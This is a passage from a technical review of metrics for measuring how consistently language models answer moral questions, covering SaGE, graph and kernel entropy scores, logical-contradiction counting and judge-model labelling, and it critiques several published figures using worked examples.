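A more literal rule would be "You should not fight battles you cannot win". If two answers were worded identically and the rule writer produced the literal rule for one and the cowardice rule for the other, the encoder would probably place the rules some distance apart, and the score would count this as inconsistency in the model under test. The cowardice rule is one of the examples Vicuna is supposed to imitate, so it may encourage this kind of addition.

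The opposite error is a rule so general that it fits conflicting advice. "Tell her" and "Don't bring it up, but don't lie if she asks" could both become "You should be honest with your friends", even though they disagree about what to do. This is the correct result if moral consistency means following the same principle, as Bonagiri defines it, but the rule omits the difference that matters to someone who cares about the advice.

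*SaGE* describes the rules as the ones the tested model followed when it answered. That goes too far, because Vicuna wrote them after reading the answers, so each rule is one model's interpretation of another model's text. Yu, Halevy and colleagues, in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, found that language models could write rules that reasonably described new exchanges but still had trouble with some scenarios. Those models are old, and a current one would probably stick closer to the answer. But when an answer gives several reasons, the model would still have to choose which one to turn into a rule.

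The step can raise or lower the score considerably. For Llama 2 7B, the reported score rises from 0.362 on answers to 0.452 on rules, while for GPT-3.5 Turbo it falls from 0.681 to 0.478. Such a fall would be unexpected if the rules mainly removed superficial differences, but it could also occur because the encoder treats short rules differently from longer answers.

Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that the rule writer can itself be inconsistent, but they expect the effect to be minor. They cite their human annotations as evidence that the rules are reliable. However, the annotators judged whether pairs of answers meant the same thing, not whether each rule fitted its answer.

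An evaluator can measure the rule writer's own variation by giving it the same question and answer several times and embedding the rules it writes. If the rules for one unchanged answer are 0.2 apart on average, even a model that repeated itself word for word would score only about 0.80. The evaluator should also repeat the test with the answer fixed and the question paraphrased, because the rule writer reads the question too, and its wording could affect the rule. People would still need to compare some of the rules with the answers, since a rule writer that always produces the same overly general rule would pass both tests.

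## Semantic Graph Entropy applied to eleven models

To test their method, Bonagiri and colleagues built a data set, the Moral Consistency Corpus, and scored eleven models from 2022 and 2023 on it. The models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiments include the only comparison of the method with people's judgments. Some of the published figures are inconsistent with each other.

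### The corpus and the scores

The corpus has five paraphrases of each of 10,000 original questions, which gives a model 50,000 questions to answer. Access to OpenAI's models was limited, so GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were given only a tenth of the corpus, and their scores come from about 1,000 of the original questions. Bonagiri and colleagues released the questions, answers and rules on a public data page, *MCC* (2024), so other researchers can recheck the results.

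| Model | SaGE on answers | SaGE on rules | BERTScore on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.243 | 0.252 | 0.355 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.263 | 0.268 | 0.369 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.277 | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.282 | 0.290 | 0.385 |
| OPT 13B | 0.312 | 0.318 | 0.412 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.405 | 0.407 | 0.499 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.584 | 0.563 | 0.648 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.362 | 0.452 | 0.564 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.595 | 0.575 | 0.660 |
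| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.478 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.568 |

Most of the names include the model's size in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters. The OPT models score higher as they get larger, but a hundredfold increase in size adds only 0.07. Meta released these models without training them to follow instructions, so their low scores may reflect rambling answers more than unstable moral views.

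The ranking of the other models depends on whether the encoder's input is answers or rules. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the highest score on answers, but on rules it is behind Llama 2 13B and Falcon 7B. GPT-4 drops from second place on answers to fifth on rules. Both GPT models score 0.203 lower on rules than on answers, while for eight of the other nine models the two scores differ by at most 0.021. If moral consistency means following equivalent rules, Llama 2 13B was the most consistent model. It also ranks first on answers when they are scored with BERTScore.

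Llama 2 7B's score on answers also looks odd. Its SaGE score is 0.28 lower than GPT-4's, although their BERTScores are almost the same. The two measures compare texts differently, so they needn't agree, but no other model departs this much from the general pattern. The table may contain an error.

Bonagiri and colleagues found that raising the temperature lowered the consistency score when they repeated the same question, but hardly changed it across paraphrases. They also conclude that consistency is independent of accuracy. However, the two have a correlation of 0.62 across their nine pairs of scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and nine models are too few to tell whether that is due to chance.

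### The exchanged GPT scores

In January 2024, Bonagiri and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was the most consistent of their models. In February, they wrote that GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than GPT-4, evidently based on the same two sets of answers with the model names swapped.

| | Name in January | Name in February | Answers, both papers | Rules, January | Rules, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
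| Higher-scoring set | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.533 | 0.478 |
| Lower-scoring set | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.478 | 0.438 |

The February names could be a correction or a new mistake. The January paper now has a note referring readers to the later version, which is a slight reason to trust the later names. But the published scores don't establish which of the two GPT models scored higher. Bonagiri nevertheless uses the February order in the thesis to challenge the assumption that larger models are more consistent, an argument that fails if the January names were right.

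The comparison between the GPT models and the others is also doubtful. The GPT scores on answers stayed the same to three decimals even though the number of paraphrases per question fell from ten to five, while the scores of the other three models that appear in both papers all changed. Llama 2 13B, for example, went from 0.538 to 0.595 and overtook Falcon 7B, which went from 0.559 to 0.584. The most likely explanation is that the GPT scores on answers came from the earlier experiment and the rest from a new one. If so, GPT-3.5's lead over Llama 2 13B on answers may partly come from a difference in set-up.

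### Giving the model a rule to follow

Bonagiri and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3.5 became more consistent when the prompt told it to keep in mind a rule of thumb that people had written for the Moral Integrity Corpus. On 500 handpicked questions, the reported SaGE score rose from 0.438 to 0.548.

The starting score of 0.438 doesn't match the main results. The BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore figures given with it (0.015, 0.151 and 0.529) are GPT-3.5's figures for rules in the main table, but GPT-3.5's SaGE score there is 0.478. The 0.438 is GPT-4's score. If 0.478 is the right baseline, the gain shrinks from 0.110 to 0.070. The thesis repeats the 0.438 baseline.

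The baseline in this experiment matches the GPT-3.5 figures in the main table to three decimals on three measures, although the main table covers about 1,000 questions and this experiment covers 500 chosen by hand. Averages over different sets of questions are unlikely to agree that closely, so the baseline was probably copied from the main table. If so, the scores before and after cover different questions, and some of the gain could come from the choice of questions.

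Some real gain is plausible, because a model given the same rule with every wording is likely to repeat it, and Vicuna would then extract similar rules from the answers. But the consistency would come from the prompt, so the experiment would show that GPT-3.5 can follow an instruction and give little evidence of how stable its own moral views are. Bonagiri and colleagues call the method naive and don't recommend it for building morally aligned systems.

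### The check against people

To compare the automatic scores with human judgments, Bonagiri and colleagues chose 500 questions that called for a moral opinion. Annotators marked each pair of answers as equivalent in meaning, not equivalent, or uncertain. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.868 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Bonagiri and colleagues then computed an entropy for each question from these judgments and correlated it with the automatic scores.

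The next table gives the Pearson correlations, where 1 would mean that the automatic score rises in a straight line with the human one. The correlations for answers are the same in both papers.

| Automatic score | Answers | Rules, January | Rules, February |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.391 | 0.619 | 0.412 |
| ROUGE | 0.459 | 0.626 | 0.476 |
| BERTScore | 0.522 | 0.618 | 0.527 |
| SGE or SaGE | 0.561 | 0.696 | 0.592 |

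It isn't clear exactly what the human score measures. Bonagiri and colleagues code an equivalent pair as 1 and a non-equivalent pair as 0, turn these numbers into a probability distribution for each question, and take its entropy. This could mean at least two things:

- They may divide each number by the total. If m pairs are equivalent, the entropy is then ln m. Five answers form ten pairs, so full agreement gives ln 10 = 2.30, and camps of three and two, with four equivalent pairs, give ln 4 = 1.39. When no pair is equivalent, the entropy is undefined.
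- They may take the entropy of the shares of ones and zeros. This is 0 when all ten pairs are equivalent, but also 0 when none are, so it would be useless as a measure of agreement.

The positive correlations fit the first reading better. But a caption in the same paper describes the human figure as an average of the annotations. An average would be simpler and would avoid both problems.

The two papers also describe the check differently. According to the January paper, three annotators judged answers to 1,000 randomly selected questions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are almost equal when computed from the same complete set of labels, so the choice of statistic can't explain the rise to 0.868. Leaving out the uncertain judgments might explain part of the rise. But 1,000 random questions and 500 handpicked ones would almost never give four answer correlations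 that match to three decimals, so at least one of the descriptions probably doesn't fit the sample used to compute them.

### What a correlation near 0.6 supports

Neither paper gives uncertainty intervals for the correlations. If the 500 questions are treated as independent, the usual approximation gives 95% intervals of 0.50 to 0.62 for SaGE on answers and 0.46 to 0.58 for BERTScore.

These intervals overlap, but both scores rate the same answers, so the gap of 0.039 could still be reliable. It is statistically significant at the 5% level if the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, but not if that correlation is 0.8. The evidence that rules work better than answers is weaker. SaGE's correlation is only 0.031 higher on rules, which wouldn't be significant even if the two versions of the score had a correlation of 0.9. The January figures show a much larger advantage for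 rules, but the later paper doesn't reproduce it.

SaGE's correlation of 0.592 with the human scores means it accounts for about 35% of their variation. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, SaGE would put two randomly chosen questions in the same order as the annotators about 70% of the time, compared with 67% for BERTScore on answers and 50% for guessing. Annotator disagreement explains little of the gap between 0.592 and a perfect correlation, because with an alpha of 0.868 a perfect automatic score could still reach about 0.93.

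SaGE is therefore too noisy to measure a model's consistency on a single question. Averaging over thousands of questions removes random errors, but not errors caused by a model's style. If one model writes long answers with many digressions, the encoder could underrate its consistency on every question. The GPT models' large drop from answers to rules suggests that such effects may be substantial. To check the ranking of models, people would have to judge each model's consistency separately, and a correlation across questions can't replace that.

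The correlation also doesn't validate the level of the scores, since adding 0.2 to every SaGE score would leave the correlation unchanged. And because the annotators judged meaning, not advice, they could reasonably have marked two answers as not equivalent when both gave the same advice but for different reasons.

### Whether 0.681 means 30% inconsistency

The thesis interprets the top SaGE score of 0.681 as showing that even the most advanced models fail to reason consistently "more than 30% of the time", evidently because 1 − 0.681 = 0.319. But SaGE is close to an average similarity between texts, so subtracting it from 1 doesn't show how often models reason inconsistently.

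Two hypothetical models could both have an average score of 0.681 but behave differently. The first always gives the same advice, but its wording and reasons vary, so any two of its answers to a question are 0.319 apart. The second gives identical answers to 68.1% of the questions and completely unrelated answers to the rest. The claim in the thesis is right only for the second model, and the average score can't be used to distinguish the two.

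The same interpretation gives strange results elsewhere. The paraphrased questions scored 0.860 in the January paper, so questions written to mean the same thing would be inconsistent 14% of the time. If consistency means following equivalent rules, the relevant top score is 0.575, so the supposed failure rate would exceed 40%. To find out how often a model changes its advice, an evaluator has to identify the advice in each answer and count the changes.

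### Evidence from newer models

More recent studies do count changes of verdict, and they find few when only the wording of a question changes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, from May 2026, reports 90 to 100% agreement across paraphrase pairs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, each with its reasoning mode on and off. Across the ten combinations of model and mode, 94 of the 100 comparisons matched. Each model's rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points, and the 100 comparisons reuse the same ten pairs, so the total is less precise than it looks.

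It would be wrong to conclude that consistency rose from 68% in 2023 to 94% in 2026, because the two figures are on different scales:

- **What counts as a difference.** A two-way verdict ignores reasons, conditions and wording, while all of these can lower a SaGE score. The first invented model above would have a verdict agreement of 100% and a SaGE score of 0.681.
- **The lowest likely score.** Two verdicts picked by coin toss match half the time. Two unrelated texts can have a similarity near 0.
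- **The form of the answer.** The 2026 study required a verdict in a fixed format and sampled three answers per wording so that it could take a majority. SaGE uses one free-form answer per wording, so a single unusual answer counts in full.

Even within the 2026 study, the result depends on what the evaluator compares. When a model received each of the 100 scenarios three times, its verdict varied on 0 to 7 of them, depending on the model and mode, while the ethical theory it named as the basis for its verdict varied on 4 to 22. Many scenarios were classics such as the trolley problem, so the models may have learned the usual answers.

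*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) provides a better comparison of old and new models. It measured the probability that a model would choose an action that breaks a moral rule. For Llama 2 7B, which is also in the SaGE table, this probability was often between 0.25 and 0.75. For GPT-5.1, it was usually close to 0 or 1. A model with such extreme probabilities will rarely change its choice when asked again, so this is fairly good evidence that newer models have more stable verdicts. It doesn't show whether their free-form advice is equally stable.

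The stability also has limits. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made small edits to their 2,939 Reddit dilemmas, such as removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, the verdicts of four models released in 2024 and 2025 changed in 7.5% of cases. The models' verdicts on the same unedited post already differed 4 to 13% of the time, so the edits had little or no effect of their own. But retelling the dilemma from another point of view changed the verdict in 24.3% of cases. The paraphrases in the Moral Consistency Corpus reword short questions, so a high SaGE score wouldn't rule out this kind of instability.

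Nobody appears to have published SaGE scores for a model released in 2025 or 2026. Nokhiz and colleagues cite the January paper but count logical contradictions instead. *TrolleyBench*, which tests models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini with follow-up questions about dilemmas, defines its own entropy score over yes-or-no replies. Current models could still answer the corpus's questions, but a direct comparison with the 2023 models would be more useful if someone also labelled the advice in the old answers. Researchers could then compare how often each generation of models changes its verdict, as well as how similar its texts are.

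## Graph scores that separate opposing camps from scattered answers

Semantic Graph Entropy gave nearly the same score to five answers split into opposing camps (0.425) and five scattered answers (0.42). Von Neumann entropy, which physicists use to describe mixtures of quantum states, separates the two cases without a cut-off. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models' answers.

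### From similarities to eigenvalues

The method starts with a square matrix of the similarities between every two of the n answers, with 1s on the diagonal for each answer's similarity to itself. Dividing the matrix by n makes the diagonal add up to 1. The sum of the diagonal (the trace) always equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, which show, roughly, how much of the answers' content lies along each independent direction of meaning. If the matrix is also positive semidefinite, meaning that no eigenvalue is negative, the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_n behave like shares, and their Shannon entropy is the von Neumann entropy of the matrix:

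H = −(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λ_n ln λ_n).

When the clusters are perfectly separate, this entropy equals cluster entropy. Suppose five answers form a group of three and a group of two, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them. An m-by-m block of ones has one non-zero eigenvalue, m. After division by five, the eigenvalues are 3/5, 2/5 and three zeros, so the entropy is that of a three-to-two split. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a matrix of this kind exists for every clustering. Their method therefore extends the cluster score to degrees of similarity between 0 and 1.

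The next table applies the formula to the two sets from the discussion of Semantic Graph Entropy, which both have a mean similarity of 0.42, and to two other sets for comparison. The score is one minus normalised entropy. The calculations are new and use invented similarities.

| Five answers | Eigenvalues | Entropy | Normalised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camps of three and two, similarity 1 within and 0 across | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
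| Camps of three and two, 0.9 within and 0.1 across | 0.572, 0.368, 0.02 three times | 0.922 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| All pairs at 0.42 | 0.536, 0.116 four times | 1.334 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| All pairs at 0.9 | 0.92, 0.02 four times | 0.390 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The camps have two large eigenvalues, one for each position. The scattered answers have one large eigenvalue for what they share and four smaller, equal ones for the ways they differ. *The Vendi Score* (2022), a measure of diversity in data, takes the exponential of the same entropy to get an effective number of distinct items. This number is about 2.5 for the camps and 3.8 for the scattered answers.

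Small differences in wording lower this score more than they lower the Semantic Graph Entropy score. Five versions of "tell her" with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.76 instead of 0.90.

It is also debatable whether the opposing camps should score higher than the scattered answers. The camps probably shouldn't if the scattered answers give five unrelated recommendations. But if the scattered answers all say to tell the friend and differ only in their reasons, someone testing an advice service would want the camps to score higher. The eigenvalues show how many directions the answers take, but not whether any two of those directions conflict.

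As with Semantic Graph Entropy, a divided model can score as more consistent than one that always gives the same advice if the encoder places opposite advice close together. If the similarity is 0.9 within the camps and 0.8 across them, the divided model scores 0.67. A model that always says to tell her, but whose reasons vary so much that every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.5, scores 0.24.

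### The version that was tested

In their experiments, Nikitin and colleagues built the matrix with an entailment model and left embeddings for later work. The model compares each pair of answers in both directions. Each time, entailment adds 1 to the weight of the link between the two answers, a neutral result adds 0.5, and a contradiction adds nothing, so the weight runs from 0 to 2.

These weights can't go directly into the formula. Suppose A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C, as can happen when the three answers give progressively less firm advice. A matrix with 1 for each match and 0 for the mismatch has an eigenvalue of −0.41, which has no real logarithm. A matrix of cosine similarities never has negative eigenvalues.

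The heat kernel solves this problem by basing the similarity of two answers on how much heat would pass between them if it flowed along the links for a time t, faster along heavier links. The kernel is e^(−tL), where the matrix L has each answer's total link weight on the diagonal and minus the individual link weights elsewhere. The kernel's eigenvalues are always positive, and the program then rescales it so that every diagonal entry is 1/n.

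*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a default time of t = 0.3. The following scores for ten invented answers use that setting and assume that the entailment model labels unrelated reasons as neutral and opposite advice as contradictory.

| Ten answers | Strict entailment clusters | Heat kernel |
|---|---|---|
| All "tell her", no reasons | 1 | 0.93 |
| All "tell her", ten unrelated reasons | 0 | 0.44 |
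| Five "tell her", five "don't tell her", no reasons | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Five "tell her", five "don't tell her", ten unrelated reasons | 0 | 0.11 |

The heat kernel is a clear improvement when the answers contain reasons. Strict clustering gives 0 both to the model that always recommends telling her and to the one that is evenly split, while the heat kernel gives them 0.44 and 0.11. The heat kernel scores differ because a neutral pair gets a heavier link than a contradictory one. But a model that gives the same advice for ten reasons still scores almost the same as one that reverses its advice half the time and gives no reasons.

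The score also depends on the number of answers. At the same setting, ten bare versions of "tell her" score 0.93, but five score only 0.58 because each answer in the smaller set has fewer links and the heat spreads more slowly. An evaluator should therefore keep the number of answers fixed and report t.

Nikitin and colleagues tested the method on 12 models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with ten answers per question. Four of the five question sets were factual, and the fifth had arithmetic word problems. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the heat kernel's AUROC averaged 0.79 over the five sets, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. For Falcon 40B Instruct, the averages were 0.79 and 0.75. These results suggest that degrees of similarity help predict factual errors, but they are not direct evidence about moral answers.

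Semantic Graph Density, the weighted mean similarity mentioned earlier, doesn't separate opposing camps from scattered answers when all pairs count equally. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models through Semantic Graph Density* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) still reports good results with it on four sets of factual questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, it beat the best rival's AUROC by 1.52% on CoQA. These results are another sign that a score can detect errors well without distinguishing the two patterns.

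### Compatible or conflicting

A person could follow both "tell her" and "tell her, gently, once you are sure", but not both "tell her" and "don't tell her". Strict clustering separates the answers in each pair, so both pairs get the same entropy. Logical Graph Uncertainty, which Dong and colleagues published in July 2026, uses the entailment model's other results to distinguish the two pairs.

1. Group the answers by two-way entailment, as usual.
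2. Where entailment holds in one direction only, draw an arrow from the more specific cluster to the more general one. In their example, "in the 1920s" points to "in the early 20th century".
3. Find the roots, which are the clusters that no other cluster entails. Give each root its own share of the answers plus the shares of all the clusters it entails. Rescale these totals to add up to 1 and compute their entropy, H.
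4. Find the proportion c of pairs of roots that contradict each other. The uncertainty is (1 + c) × H.

The table shows what happens when five of ten answers are "tell her" and the other five are something else. Values are in nats.

| The other five answers | Cluster entropy | Logical Graph Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell her, gently" | 0.693 | 0 |
| "Tell her, gently, once you are sure" | 0.693 | 0 or 0.693 |
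| "Don't tell her" | 0.693 | 1.386 |

The middle row has two values because the sentence is both more and less demanding than "tell her". "Gently" adds a requirement, while "once you are sure" removes the duty in some circumstances, so strictly speaking neither answer entails the other. That gives two compatible roots and an uncertainty of 0.693. But an entailment model could easily classify the longer answer as a more detailed version of the shorter one. That leaves one root and an uncertainty of 0, and the condition doesn't affect the score. Both values are lower than the value for a real conflict, as long as the model doesn't misclassify the condition as a contradiction.

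Two features of the formula cause problems with moral answers. The first is that a general answer counts towards every root that entails it. Suppose eight answers say "talk to him first", one says "talk to him first, then tell her", and one says "talk to him first, and never tell her". The last two are the roots, and each receives its own tenth plus the eight tenths it entails, so after rescaling they have half each. They contradict each other, and the uncertainty is 1.386, the same as for an even split between opposite recommendations. Cluster entropy is a more reasonable 0.639. "Talk to him first" can be the model's whole advice, whereas a vague date may well be a less precise version of a specific one.

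The second is that unrelated reasons still count as uncertainty. In the earlier example of ten answers that all say to tell her but give different pairs of reasons, strict clustering produced an entropy of 1.75 nats. None of the answers entails or contradicts another, so Logical Graph Uncertainty is also 1.75, higher than the 1.386 for a model that reverses its advice half the time. An evaluator who cares about advice would need to remove the reasons first, as with strict entailment.

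Dong and colleagues tested the method on four sets of factual questions, using eight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that answered in one brief sentence. They ranked six methods by AUROC, by the accuracy of the answers left after discarding uncertain ones, and by calibration, or how well the size of a score matches the error rate. The new method had an average rank of 1.76, compared with 2.08 for Kernel Language Entropy and 2.89 for semantic entropy. Most of its lead over Kernel Language Entropy came from calibration, since their ranks on AUROC alone were 1.54 and 1.63. Its AUROC was up to 0.071 higher than that of semantic entropy, but very slightly lower in a few cases.

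Dong and colleagues also checked whether the entailment model was logically coherent. Its one-way entailments were transitive 97.0% of the time, and its contradictions held in both directions 92.8% of the time. Those are good rates for short factual sentences, but coherent labels can still be wrong, and long answers are harder. The researchers leave long texts to future work because a program would first have to split each answer into claims and match them across answers.

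### Counting contradictions between moral answers

Nokhiz and colleagues looked for contradictions in longer moral answers, using formal logic instead of an entailment model. They wrote four scenarios, including one about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps forgetting that her husband is dead. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts reflecting each of three schools of ethics: deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (consequences) and virtue ethics (character). Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each answered the 36 prompts once, giving 108 answers.

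Gemini-based agents and human annotators together translated each answer into modal logic, which has symbols for "necessarily", "possibly" and "obligatory". Nokhiz and colleagues then compared the three answers that a model gave for the same scenario and school. Each set of three answers formed three pairs, for a total of 108 pairs.

The 78% comes from the dementia scenario with deontological prompts, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. A 95% interval would run from about 45% to 94% even if the nine pairs were independent, and they aren't, because one unusual answer affects two of a model's three pairs. GPT-OSS and Mistral each had two conflicting pairs, which is what a single unusual answer would produce.

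This was also the most extreme of 12 combinations of scenario and school. The cells of the three results tables add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs (18%), with nine for deontology, seven for utilitarianism and three for virtue ethics. The overall averages printed for utilitarianism and virtue ethics, 22% and about 14%, are too high, since the cells give 19% and 8%. Llama accounts for ten of the conflicts, GPT-OSS for five and Mistral for four.

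The prompts also differed in more than wording. In the dementia scenario, one prompt says that lying violates a duty to be truthful and asks, "Is this morally correct?", where "this" means lying. Another says that telling the truth puts a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person and asks the same question, but there "this" means telling the truth. A model with a settled view should still give compatible answers, but a conflict could come from misreading the question or going along with its framing, as well as from applying deontology inconsistently.

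Translation errors may matter even more, and each of the three conflicts worked through in the main text is doubtful:

- **Dementia.** Llama wrote in one answer that the moral correctness of the choice depends on motivations and consequences. In another, it wrote that this depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. The translation turns "depends on" into "if and only if", and the paper treats the mismatch between the two conditions as an inconsistency. But both statements could be true, and the answers read much alike. The translation also uses one symbol for the correctness of both choices, lying and telling the truth.
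- **Library funding.** One answer calls spending on smaller branches "morally justifiable" and a correct decision. The translation makes it obligatory. The other answer says that favouring busy branches could also be justifiable, which contradicts an obligation but not a permission.
- **Dismissing an employee.** One answer says that dismissal may be the only correct option if the company allows no exceptions, and the other that it is crucial to explore alternatives first. These conflict only on the added assumption that upholding the policy rules out exploring alternatives. The example is from Llama, yet the results table lists no conflicts for Llama in this scenario under virtue ethics.

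A small error rate in the translation could produce many false conflicts, because each pair contains many statements and one mistranslated statement can make the whole pair appear to conflict. The dementia pair has 11 statements. If each had an independent 2% chance of creating a false contradiction, about 20% of such pairs would appear to conflict, slightly more than the 18% observed overall. The main text gives no error rate for the translation. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that translation can lose nuance when an answer is ambiguous or hedged, as most of the quoted answers are.

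The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often these models contradict themselves, and it doesn't establish 78% as a general rate. The approach is still worth developing. A stronger test would use true paraphrases, collect several answers to each, and have people who hadn't seen the formulas judge whether the original texts conflict.

### A consistency score that doesn't compare answers

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Consistency Pipeline*, use the word "consistency" for something else. Their program generated 500 ethical prompts about topics such as fairness and privacy, put them to GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek, and rated every answer separately on three scales:

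- Lexical integrity, with a weight of 0.30, is meant to detect biased or degraded language.
- Semantic safety, with a weight of 0.35, falls as a toxicity score rises.
- Reasoning coherence, also with a weight of 0.35, is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the answer.

The last scale measures whether the answer stays on topic, not whether its reasoning is sound. "Tell her, because she trusts you" and "don't tell her, because she trusts you" could get nearly identical ratings on all three scales.

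Jamshidi and colleagues report moral consistency above 92% for both models. They calculate consistency as 1 minus the standard deviation of the ratings, which gives 0.933 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.928 for DeepSeek. These high scores mean that the ratings varied little from prompt to prompt. The score can't fall below 0.5, because ratings between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. A model whose answers were all equally toxic and equally off topic would score 1.

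Other parts of the pipeline compare ratings between the two models and between successive rounds of testing. But none of the pipeline's formulas compares one answer with another, so a model could reverse its advice every time and still get a high score.

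## Judge models that extract a stance, and the errors they make

The graph scores are low for ten answers that offer the same advice for different reasons. An evaluator can avoid this problem by telling a judge model to consider only the advice. But judges misread some answers, and some kinds of misreading raise the entropy while others lower it.

### Free grouping and fixed stances

Some evaluators let the judge define its own groups, as GPT-5-mini did with medical advice in *Calibrated?*. Others give it a fixed list of stances and have it label each answer separately.

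Free grouping can capture positions nobody foresaw. If two of ten answers to the infidelity question say to give the partner a week to confess, the judge can put them in their own group. With a fixed list of for, against, conditional and none, it would probably label them conditional. But fixed labels make scores easier to compare, because the categories and the divisor stay the same for every model and question. The labels are also easier to check, since a person can judge each one by reading a single answer.

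*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) is an early study that used fixed labels. It tested whether models kept to one side when the wording, language or format of a question changed, using about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from euthanasia to Thanksgiving. In the open-ended format, a model wrote a paragraph of arguments about the question. Llama 3 then picked the answer the paragraph leaned towards, which counted as supporting or opposing the topic. The prompt asked for arguments, not an opinion, so a balanced paragraph was a valid response, but the main analysis had no label for one. Adding a neutral option made no significant difference to the consistency scores.

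To check the labels, Moore and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o label the same paragraphs. The three judges had a median Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.7. This check compares the models only with each other, and Moore and colleagues warn that all three could systematically miss the same features.

Fixed stances also require a rule for which side each answer is on. For instance, a "yes" to "Do you support the concept of factory farming?" counts as opposing animal rights. GPT-4 wrote these rules, and two of the researchers checked them and had to swap the sides for 9 of 139 controversial questions in English, 21 of 113 in Chinese and 22 of 133 in German. If a model takes the same side on five related questions but one of the rules is backwards, the labels split four to one, and the entropy is 0.500 nats instead of 0.

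Most of the models were somewhat less consistent in the open-ended format than in multiple choice. Labelling errors could explain part of this difference, because only the open-ended answers went through a judge.

### How labelling errors change the entropy

Suppose a model always answers "tell her", and the judge randomly mislabels 10% of its answers as "stay out of it". The expected label shares are 0.9 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.325 nats, although the true entropy is 0.

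More generally, if a share p of the answers say "tell her" and the judge swaps the two labels at a rate e, the expected share of "tell her" labels is

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If the error rate is below one half, q is at least as close to an even split as p, so these errors cannot lower the entropy of the expected shares. The table gives this entropy in nats.

| True split | No errors | 5% errors | 10% errors |
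|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.325 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.325 | 0.405 | 0.471 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.500 | 0.539 | 0.573 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The judge's errors have the largest effect on the scores of the most consistent models and no effect on the score of a model whose answers are evenly divided. As a result, consistent and inconsistent models look more alike than they are. This is a particular problem with recent models, which rarely change their verdicts.

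Entropy is also very sensitive to the first answer that differs. With ten answers, one wrong label raises the entropy from 0 to 0.325 nats, and a second adds only 0.175. Moore and colleagues point out that when one of nine answers disagrees, the entropy is already about half its maximum for two classes. They preferred a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each answer's probabilities for the two sides with a central distribution and reacts less to a single dissenting answer.

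A judge can also make the same mistake every time. If it always counts "tell only if certain" as "tell", it merges the two stances, just as a loose cut-off can, and hides real disagreement. The entropy of the ten answers again falls from 1.030 to 0.500 nats, and with four fixed stances the consistency score rises from 0.26 to 0.64. Random errors have the opposite effect, making a consistent model look inconsistent.

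The effect of a judge's errors on the score depends on how they are distributed as well as how many there are. A judge that reverses the stance of every answer to one question in ten gets 10% of its labels wrong. If the model is perfectly consistent, the entropy is still 0 for every question, because the wrong labels for each question agree with each other. If the same number of errors were scattered at random, many questions would have an entropy above 0.

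### A judge that never chose "it depends"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested whether 16 models kept the same view of an action when the question was reversed. In one of their 14 dilemmas, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. One version asked the models to agree or disagree with a proposal that he should rob the store, and another used a proposal that he should not. Two more versions mentioned the goal of saving his daughter. Each model answered each version 30 times. With some extra runs at temperature 0, this gave about 27,000 decisions.

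A program converted each decision into a stance on the action, counting disagreement with "should not rob" as support for the robbery. That rule is too simple, since someone who rejects a prohibition may only think the action is permissible. Two annotators sorted 198 responses into five classes to see how often the labels were wrong.

The program had labelled 102 of these responses as endorsing the action, but 39 of them (38%) did not endorse it. Permissibility accounts for only one of the 39 errors. In 25 of them, the response opposed the action. For instance, a model might disagree that the repairman should not rob the store, then explain why robbery is wrong. The sample deliberately included extra responses to the negated versions, where the errors were concentrated, so the 38% is not an estimate for all 27,000 decisions. None of the nine endorsement labels for the plain "should" version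 was wrong, compared with 26 of 57 for the version that negated the goal.

In 26 of the 198 responses (13%), the reasons contradicted the decision. Four small open models (1 to 4 billion parameters) produced 21 of these contradictions, and the other 12 models produced only five. Such contradictions are therefore probably much rarer in leading models.

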